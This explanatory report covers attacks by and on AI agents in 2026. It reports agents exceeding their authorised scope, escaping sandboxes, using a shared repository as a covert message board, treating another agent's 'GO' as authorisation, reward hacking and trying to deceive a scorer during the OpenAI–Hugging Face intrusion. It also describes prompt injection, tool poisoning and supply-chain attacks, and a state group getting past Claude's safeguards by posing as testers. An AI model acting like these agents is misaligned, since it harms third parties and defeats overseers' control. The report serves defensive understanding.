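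Attackers have tried this outside the laboratory. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the vendor Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file, which coding agents treat as instructions, in a customer's downloads folder. The file resembled engineering notes but told the agent to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, which prove that a user has already signed in. The company says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage, and it reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It never established how the file had arrived, but assumed that a compromised website had made the browser download it.

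An agent that reads security logs is a particularly problematic target. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes a firm that used agents to search its logs for signs of attack. Intruders put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests. The agent treated it as an order and stopped recording their activity, and a later message told it to resume. Merveille doesn't name the firm, so this is only an anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible because outsiders choose much of the text that logs record.

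It is unclear how common such attacks are. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory. Demonstrations by researchers show that a weakness exists but give little indication of how often criminals use it.

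### Memory, tools and connectors

Many harnesses save notes from one run for use in later ones. An attacker who can influence what an agent saves doesn't need to be present when the agent acts on it. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack in which a single interaction steered an agent's later responses to an output the attacker had chosen beforehand. The experiments took place mostly in controlled environments and used harmless outputs. *SEAL* cites an attack in which the planted text lies dormant in the agent's memory or skills (packages of instructions it loads for particular kinds of task) until a later request activates it. An investigator who reads only the transcript of the harmful run would then see the agent following its own notes.

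Agents also read text that comes with their tools. They commonly connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called an MCP server offers tools to an agent and describes each one. Tool poisoning hides instructions in these descriptions. The vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the company found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills it flagged as suspicious. None of the flagged skills ran code on installation, so a scanner that looks only for such code would have missed them all. The percentages cover only flagged components, and the share among all components would be much lower.

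Checking a tool before installing it may not help for long. Ox found that 67% of the MCP servers it examined ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, so nobody else could verify the code, and a publisher could change it at any time.

### Supply-chain attacks on coding assistants

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises a component that the victim already trusts. Coding assistants are attractive targets because they run on developers' machines, which often hold credentials for a company's code and cloud accounts.

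On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that no more than 5,000 users were affected. The malicious code ran when the editor loaded the extension, without a click from the user. It gave the attacker lasting access by adding a key for remote login and opening a connection to the attacker's server. It also sent out details of the machine and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 stored settings that looked like credentials, which was enough to show the attacker which machines to search first. Phorion, which discovered the tampering, said it found the extension on Open VSX, a separate public marketplace, but a researcher at Manifold Security disputes that the Open VSX version was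 compromised.

The attack did not manipulate a language model, and the same code would have worked inside a spelling checker. The assistant mattered because many developers had installed it on machines worth breaking into, and because updates now often arrive without a person looking at them.

Attackers can also target an agent's configuration files. In a campaign against cryptocurrency companies, suspected North Korean attackers posed as recruiters and persuaded employees to run malicious "diagnostic" scripts. They then changed a settings file in the companies' code repositories so that starting Claude Code would download a backdoor, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. One altered file in a shared repository can therefore expose every developer who opens the project with Claude Code.

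Worms, which are programs that spread themselves, exploit the same weakness. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm that attached itself to seven configuration files. Three belonged to the AI assistants Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. The others belonged to an ordinary editor and three package managers, the programs that install software libraries, so AI tools are not the only ones with files that run code when opened. Antipov's *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (2026) reports on SANDWORM_MODE, which steals developers' keys and spreads through coding assistants using a fake MCP server, a method that works only where an agent is present.

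### Credentials and combined permissions

Each credential an agent holds is another that an attacker could steal. An agent also combines permissions that were previously separate. Suppose a support agent can read messages from the public, look up customer records and send email. Three administrators each approved one of these permissions, and each permission looked harmless on its own. A stranger could then send a support message that gets the agent to email out customer records, although none of the administrators approved that combination.

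The number of such routes grows faster than the number of connections. If an agent can read from *a* systems and write to *b* others, it can carry data along *a* × *b* routes. With three of each there are nine routes, and with ten of each there are a hundred. An employee with the same accounts could do the same, but he would probably hesitate if a stranger messaged him asking him to. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, makes the general point that when an agent has broader permissions than its task needs, one misdirected step can give it access far beyond what the request required.

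Recent data thefts show how much an attacker can reach with one credential. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion. In one case, they stole a developer's token and about three hours later had administrator rights over everything the victim ran in the cloud. In another, they broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic doesn't say the developer's token came from an agent. But coding agents often run with their developer's token, so a successful prompt injection might let an attacker start the same escalation without stealing the token.

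Attackers also steal access to the models. The same group used one victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day after intruders took over companies' AI accounts. Cybersecurity Dive, also citing Google's findings, reports that hackers target companies' own AI models to steal credentials and take over cloud environments.

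Intruders can also hide by posing as agents. In the cryptocurrency campaign, the attackers created access tokens and named them after Microsoft's Copilot. An administrator who expects AI assistants to create tokens and fetch code at odd hours could easily overlook a token created by an attacker.

### Old weaknesses at a lower price

Attackers' agents don't add entry points to a system. They also leave its attack surface unchanged under Manadhata and colleagues' measure, which defines effort as the access rights an attacker needs rather than the hours of work. But cheaper labour allows more attempts, which enlarges the risk surface by raising the probability that someone uses each entry point.

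Agents may make it profitable to attack small firms that were never worth a specialist's time. An attempt is profitable on average if its chance of success times the value of success exceeds its cost. Suppose stolen data would sell for $10,000. If an attempt takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, its chance of success must exceed 10%. If an agent can make the attempt for $85, AISI's estimate for one long run with Claude Opus 4.6, the chance only has to exceed 0.85%.

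One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets developers had left in the code. Developers have long made this mistake, and the affiliate used an existing scanning tool, so it is hard to say how much of this needed AI. Still, according to Anthropic, this search and a similar collection of stolen developer tokens gave the affiliate initial access in most of their confirmed breaches. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* describes another case, in which a criminal working from a victim's cloud account used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

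Defenders can run the same searches on their own software, starting before they publish it. Whoever searches first has the advantage, and many owners of those 1.8 million apps probably never searched theirs.

### The arithmetic of many actions

An agent can also cause a breach without an attacker, by going outside its authorised scope during ordinary work. Suppose each action has an independent chance *p* of 1 in 10,000 of doing so. The chance that at least one of *n* actions goes out of scope is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 1 − e^(−*np*) when *p* is small.

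| Actions | Expected crossings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of crossing a boundary on each action, independent of its other actions, the chance of at least one crossing passes one half at about 6,900 actions. To keep that chance at 1% over 10,000 actions, the rate per action would have to fall to about one in a million. Confirming with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about three million test actions with no crossings.

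The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and so is independence, which fails in several ways. The expected number of crossings is *np* whether or not the actions are independent. It also equals the chance of at least one crossing times the average number of crossings when there are any. Therefore

P(at least one) = *np* / (average number of crossings, given at least one)

When boundary crossings come in clusters, the same average rate produces fewer incidents with more crossings in each. Suppose a hundred agents take a hundred actions each and all rely on one connector. There is a 1% chance that someone has poisoned the connector, in which case each action has a 1% chance of crossing a boundary; otherwise, no action crosses one. The average is still 1 in 10,000 per action, but the chance of any crossing is about 1%, not the 63% that the simple formula gives by treating actions as independent.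 When crossings do happen, there are about a hundred of them, far more than the formula predicts.

Retries, by contrast, make the estimate too low. The rate of 1 in 10,000 might come from watching agents do routine work, which does not include looking for a way around a block. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions are retries, ten for each of 20 blocked tasks, and each retry has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing a boundary. If the other 9,800 actions keep the 1 in 10,000 rate, the chance of at least one crossing rises from 63% to 95%, although retries are only 2% of the actions.

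This assumes that retries are independent, which they may not be. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that when a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) collects many successful injections, they may be one attack repeated. Suppose an attack has a 0.5% chance of working on a given agent. If 250 rewordings of it were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 71%. If they all work or fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 0.5%.

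If an agent tells others about a route only after getting through, they may follow it, so crossings cluster but the first one is no more likely. If agents share what has failed, as they could on a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, they waste fewer attempts and the first crossing becomes more likely. Perhaps no single company can measure these effects. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

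### Whether more actions mean more risk

The argument from numbers to danger has five steps:

1. Every action an agent takes has some chance of crossing a boundary.
2. Taking further actions doesn't make the other actions safer.
3. So the chance of at least one crossing rises with the number of actions.
4. Some crossings do harm that nothing else in the system prevents.
5. So the expected harm rises with the number of actions.

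Premise 2 is false for some actions. An agent that runs tests before changing a live system, or checks whose data it is about to delete, takes more actions and is probably safer for it. The argument also needs a comparison. If a person would do the same job in 50 actions and an agent takes 500, the agent is the riskier choice only if its rate per action is more than a tenth of the person's. (I know of no good measurement of either rate.)

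A sceptic could accept the arithmetic and still doubt that agents add much to the attack surface, since what they reach was mostly open already. Google's researchers, describing intrusions in which attackers used agents, wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that attackers still get in through stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Anyone could have found the keys in those 1.8 million apps. On this view, a company that fixes its old weaknesses has little to fear from agents in particular.

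This is sound advice to the company, but it doesn't show that the risk is unchanged. A weakness that nobody had time to look for did no harm, but it begins to matter when searching takes little time. There are also exceptions to "mostly". In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit held by an attacker that Google believed AI had helped to develop. Google later counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, though one month is a small sample and the count doesn't show that AI caused the rise. The objection also doesn't apply to prompt injection, because a mailbox is exposed to that attack only if an agent reads it.

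The better reply to the argument concerns premise 1. Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its current task requires. If an agent has no permission to open the payroll system and no way to obtain it, the chance that it opens the system is zero for each action and still zero after ten million actions. A written instruction to leave payroll alone may reduce the chance to one in a million per action, which still adds up over many actions. Isolation does the same for whole systems by running the agent where it has no connection to them. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen permission remains useful.

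The poisoned Claude Code extension shows that such limits can work even after an attack has succeeded. The planted login key was useless unless the machine accepted remote logins. Turning those on requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows machines. Cursor says the attacker could not have logged in to those machines through the connection the extension opened. But Phorion warned that a Mac with remote login already on was fully exposed, and the extension sent out information about each machine whether or not remote login was on.

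Expiry dates on credentials give only limited protection. If the stolen AI key had expired after an hour, the thief could not have used it for three weeks without renewing it. But a one-day limit would not have stopped the intruders who became administrators in three hours. Expiry also doesn't help if an intruder can use a token to create new ones, as the attackers in the cryptocurrency campaign did. An agent's credential should therefore not carry the right to issue others, even if it expires quickly.

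Isolation can fail because sandboxes have flaws. This brings back premise 1 in a weaker form, with a very small chance instead of zero, and an agent skilled at finding flaws increases that chance. Dehghantanha concludes that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and that no single safeguard is reliable against the worst inputs. The survey recommends treating the model's code as untrusted and having other software check it before anything runs.

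Least privilege also makes agents less useful. It is easy to apply to an agent that sorts invoices, because someone can list what the job requires. But companies often choose agents for work whose steps nobody can predict, and tight permissions will then block legitimate actions as well as harmful ones. The company can grant broad permissions at the start and accept a larger attack surface, or it can make the agent request each new permission and have a person review the requests.

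## When agents exceed their authorised scope

An agent's credentials determine what it can do, while its authorised scope is what the person responsible for it has permitted. Under the principle of least privilege, the two should match. When the credentials allow more than the scope does, only the agent's training and instructions keep it within scope.

An agent's instructions rarely match its authorised scope exactly, because nobody writes down the full scope. An employee who asks an agent to correct a sales report implicitly permits it to read the sales data and implicitly forbids it to break into a supplier's server. The employee also can't authorise the agent to use other people's accounts without their permission. A password left on a public web page will work for anyone who finds it, but only the account's owner can give permission to use it.

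An agent given a legitimate task sometimes breaks into someone else's system because that looks like a way to finish the task, even though no person wants the attack. In other attacks, the agent is doing what someone wants. A criminal who sends an agent to break into a bank has no right to authorise the attack, but the agent stays within the scope he gave it. A hijacked agent, such as a coding assistant that obeys an instruction planted in a project description, serves an outsider against its operator's wishes.

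Refusals and account bans work against criminals, and a harness that stops untrusted text from triggering actions works against hijacking. Neither helps much when an agent's own task leads it to attack a system. The operator then depends on containment, monitoring and whatever the model learned in training about where to stop.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the most fully documented case so far of agents attacking a third party to finish their own tasks. The case is complicated because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack something. They were working on the ExploitGym benchmark, where an agent proves that its exploit works by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified vulnerability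 and warned them that any other approach would fail. At least some agents understood this limit. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

### From a missing file to a message board

OpenAI ran these agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. Many tasks require installing software, so OpenAI let agents fetch packages from Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory could download packages from the internet, so an agent that could manipulate it might reach the internet through it. Because agents with unrelated tasks used the same copy of Artifactory with the same credential, they could also read what others had written there.

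Agents first showed signs of exceeding their scope during training on office and research tasks, rather than in hacking tests. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet on 8 May using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. After a long search for a workaround, the agent tried to attack the Artifactory repository. The attack failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the repository. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the repository as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a security flaw, because a shared credential let them write files, but they didn't have permission to use the repository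 this way.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory, partly with information from the board. An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this at about the same time. This was one of several early signals that the company now says it could have acted on sooner.

On 11 June, OpenAI began training the model that would lead the attack on Hugging Face, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The model was a research prototype, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. The company trained it for persistence and for collaboration among agents while the message board and the route to the internet were both in use.

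On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the Artifactory repository. By 4 July, their heavy activity had made it stop working. OpenAI's staff took it offline, removed the shared credential, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. They then rebuilt Artifactory, which also erased the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. These measures suited a break-in to one server but did little about agents communicating with each other and searching for ways out, because the people leading the response didn't yet know how important that behaviour was.

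### The intrusion

On 8 July, agents were back on the internet through another flaw in Artifactory. They also found a new way to leave messages, by putting them in folder names. That evening, an agent that had judged its task impossible in its reasoning text posted a request for ideas. Wijk and colleagues found that three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On 9 July, agents took control of an online application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI to work from, though they did not breach Modal's own platform. They also used a leaked credential to store tools and more credentials in an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name.

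The next day, an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It checked that they worked and posted them to the board. Up to this point, the agents could do only what those users could do. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to extract settings from the server that processed it. One of Hugging Face's servers processed the dataset and returned some of its own settings, including internal credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, an agent got one of these servers to run its commands.

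The attack then moved quickly through the usual stages of an intrusion. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process users' datasets, and collected credentials from them. On at least one machine they gained full control of the operating system. Hugging Face manages its servers in groups called clusters. Around midnight on 11 July, a stolen credential gave an agent read-only administrator access to one cluster. A few hours later, agents started their own programs in connected clusters, one of them with high privileges, so they could now change Hugging Face's systems as well as view them. The agents went from first running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

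One agent then downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from the CyberGym benchmark. Others used stolen credentials to join Hugging Face's internal network and copied four private code repositories early on 13 July. An agent also altered a private repository and submitted the change for approval under a bland description, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. The attack ended on 13 July when Hugging Face locked the agents out. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions from the attack.

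OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. The agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems and by 19 July had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI noticed the activity that day. On 20 July, it contacted Hugging Face about credentials its investigators had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion.

### How many agents took part

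Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers also use.

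If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. This is an extreme case of clustered boundary crossings, with hundreds of agents in a single incident. Testing agents one at a time would show how often they look for a way out, but not how readily they follow others that have found one.

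The agents also divided the work. One agent with a large remaining budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might produce information for the others. Coordination was often poor: agents overwrote each other's files, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when none did.

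At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' software had classed as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why but think an outside process probably ended the runs. The attack therefore lost most of its organisers more than a day before it ended, so the agents might have done more damage with more time.

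### Why the agents left their tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as its designer intended. Reinforcement learning can make this a habit. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a workaround that produces the right result scores as high as doing the task properly.

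OpenAI found such rewards in the training behind the incident. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, using an interface that showed only how the original responded to test inputs. It found a flaw in the interface, copied the original and received a reward. Another had to publish a post on a test website with a particular time stamp, although the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed and used them to change the time. It was also rewarded.

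OpenAI then searched the reasoning text from one of the training runs that contributed to the research prototype. As training went on, agents probed infrastructure outside the task more often. Unauthorised communication between them stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, in which they shared data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects that the habit of communicating spread from exercises in which agents were supposed to collaborate. These findings make the explanation plausible, but showing how much of July's behaviour came from the faulty rewards would require a comparison with a model trained without them.

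The tasks themselves contributed as well. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That is more than the 22% that remained unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or earlier models obtained some of the flags another way. The second is quite possible because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, not how the agent got it.

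Participation in the message board also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning text that OpenAI allowed an agent to produce. The company allowed some agents far more than its products do, to measure their maximum capability. It concludes that persistence can amplify misaligned behaviour. But an agent that works for several days also has more time to come across a message board, and finds more agents there when it does. The published figures don't separate this growing opportunity to cross boundaries from a growing willingness to do so.

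Agents on the board treated messages from other agents almost as if they came from the person in charge. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another agent, which had no more right to permit the attack than the first, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent then went ahead, and in its reasoning text it welcomed the message as an authorisation. This resembles a prompt injection, except that the instruction comes from a fellow agent instead of an attacker.

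Ignorance of the rules explains little of this behaviour, since many agents wrote in their reasoning text that the attack was out of scope, and some asked whether it was ethical. One justified continuing by writing, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents refused to take part. Others observed odd limits. For example, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner from a hijacked machine to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people). Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents whose reasoning text mentioned the option of alerting a human, and none of them did so.

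### What the agents were looking for

Published accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to take test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI's technical report still describes them as cheating by looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

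The difference arose because, on the first night, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task without hacking the target. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that a second check would examine their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended vulnerability. An agent with an impossible task could never pass such a check honestly. The agents therefore used the board to research ways to deceive the scorer, which included trying to alter transcripts. They were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, or even part of the scoring system.

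To test this reading, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, when most were joining. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its source code or information about it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
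| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two main reasons are almost tied, with 97 and 89 mentions. When the tagging agents chose one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. These numbers are uncertain because the tagging agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check the tags in detail. The records category is also ambiguous, since an agent might want another agent's transcript either to copy its solution or to see how the scorer had judged it.

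Even so, Wijk and colleagues' account fits the sequence of events better. Agents that already had the flag had little reason to steal it, and no working exploit exists for an impossible task. OpenAI has moved closer to this view and now says that reasoning about the scorer led many agents to continue the attack days after they had found the correct flag.

The agents' motive affects which safeguards would have helped. If they had wanted answers, OpenAI could have reduced the temptation by keeping answers off the internet. That would have done little to deter agents that already had the flag and were worried about how someone would judge it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check they feared, so they could have submitted their flags on 9 July and received full marks. Attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

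### Other incidents in 2026

Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have attacked real systems during tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In a misconfigured hacking test, an agent may attack a real company because it believes the company is part of the exercise. The victim is harmed just as much as if the agent had written in its reasoning that the target was out of bounds and attacked anyway, but the fault lies more in the test's design than in the agent's restraint.

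AISI's exercise had 122 runs, about 17 per model. These are enough to show that agents sometimes act against real people outside their task, but too few to rank the models by how often they do so. Wijk and colleagues mention similar message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, so the boards were not unique to OpenAI.

AISI later measured this behaviour in a full simulation, where an agent could do no harm. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports how often agents completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside their scope. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (Classifiers are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and replies.)

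Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, but in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be right, because most coding tasks offer little reason to attack anyone. AISI also counted completed attacks, so its figure combines how often a model tries to attack with how often it succeeds. If Sol and Astra tried equally often and Astra succeeded four times as often, Astra's rate would still be four times as high. Separating the two factors would require counting attempts as well as completions.

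### Tests with the safeguards off

One reasonable objection is that these incidents are weak evidence about the agents that companies and consumers use. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers, given the agents unusually large budgets and set them hacking tasks, some of them impossible. Most of the attackers ran on a prototype that no customer will use. Ordinary agents have a system prompt, a standing set of instructions in which the developer tells them to stay within bounds. In some settings a second model also reviews risky actions before the harness carries them out.

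OpenAI has tested part of this objection. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how likely a model is to compromise infrastructure outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI says this likelihood can be more than 100 times lower with the production harness and system prompt. It also ran its reviewing model on some of the July transcripts and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

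A 100-fold reduction would be a very large improvement and suggests that the model's instructions matter a great deal, but the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI produced the figure itself, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how effective safeguards are. The OpenAI technical report attributes the result to "preliminary experiments" and says that the propensity "can drop" by this much, which is weaker than saying that it usually does. The report names the ChatGPT harness in one place and the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. It gives neither the number of runs nor the rate before the change, so outsiders cannot work out how many agents would still exceed their authorised scope.

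The remaining rate matters because so many agents run. If 3% of runs compromise outside infrastructure under test conditions and 0.03% do so with the production harness, the expected number among 30,000 runs falls from 900 to 9. Whether nine is acceptable depends on what else the agents can reach. Agents isolated from each other may make nine separate attempts, most of which might fail. But if they share a repository where one can post credentials and working tools for the others, a single success could spread to many more, as it did in July. OpenAI's evaluation measures whether an agent compromises infrastructure, but it is unclear from the published description whether the agents could encounter others that had already done so.

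The objection is also weaker for the events of May than for those of July. The agents with the spreadsheet and the missing protein file did not set out to hack anything. They had a broken task and a tool that could do more than OpenAI intended, and customers' agents will encounter both. A production system prompt might have stopped them, but a classifier that screens for hacking requests would not have flagged a request to complete a spreadsheet, so it would have had to detect the attack on Artifactory as it happened.

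GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is further evidence that the problem was not limited to an unusual prototype. Only about 5% of the agents involved ran on Sol, but one of them reproduced an exploit against Hugging Face's servers and others copied private data. The Sol agents ran with reduced safeguards, so customers would not necessarily see the same behaviour, but the attack shows that OpenAI's product relied on those safeguards for some of its good behaviour.

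Capability tests require safeguards to be off, so developers will keep running their newest models without the usual protections, often before they know what those models can do. The sandbox is then the main barrier between the agent and other people's computers. OpenAI's sandbox depended on a package repository in which the agents found a series of previously unknown flaws.

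## How far attackers have automated their operations

Nobody at OpenAI intended the company's agents to break into Hugging Face, but criminals and spies use agents to break into systems deliberately, and security companies caught many of them doing so in 2026. Press reports often call these attacks "autonomous", but that word can describe both a model writing one script for a human hacker and an agent choosing its own victims.

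### A scale of attacker autonomy

Attacker autonomy is the extent to which an attack goes ahead without human decisions. A person or software has to choose the target, decide each step and approve the consequential ones, such as copying data out of a network.

| Level | Who chooses the target | Who decides each step | Who approves consequential steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | A person | A person, with a model's advice or code | A person |
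| Supervised | A person | The agent, with a person stepping in | A person |
| Delegated | A person | The agent | Nobody |
| Self-directed | The agent, within a general aim | The agent | Nobody |

The scale measures how much control the AI has, not how skilled the attacker is, so a self-directed agent may fail at everything it tries, and an expert who only asks a model for advice may be very dangerous.

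One operation can also move between levels of automation. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed a small program that carried out commands from a model on their own server. They used it to secure lasting access within two minutes and map the network in about five hours. A few days later, they moved between machines, stole credentials and exported a database in under an hour.

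### Espionage with a person in charge

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, puts the number of targets at about 30, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing defences. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. People reportedly chose the targets and approved the removal of data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*.

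That percentage is a share of the work, and a person who does a tenth of the work can still control the operation. It matters because attackers who spend only 10% to 20% as much time on each target as before can attack five to ten times as many with the same staff. The figure comes from Anthropic, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as autonomous or as successful as reported. Anthropic later observed that the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk groups do. They differed from those groups by building a harness that let the agent link one stage of the attack to the next.

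By the following summer, attackers could download such a harness. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator types in a target and an objective, and ARTEX splits the objective into tasks for specialised agents. The operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek.

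On 17 October, a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. A single ARTEX controller ran the attacks for 11 days, mostly with DeepSeek's models. Recovered transcripts show an operator stepping in at decision points. Help Net Security reports that, during the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file of authentication keys that had probably not been changed since. The agent used them to forge an administrator's token and read the organisation's mail.

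It is unclear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that attackers broke into nine organisations and were active afterwards. But The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company also spoke of about 140 compromised targets, including some in which it had only moderate confidence. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 4.5% to 70%.

### The FBI's alert on ARTEX

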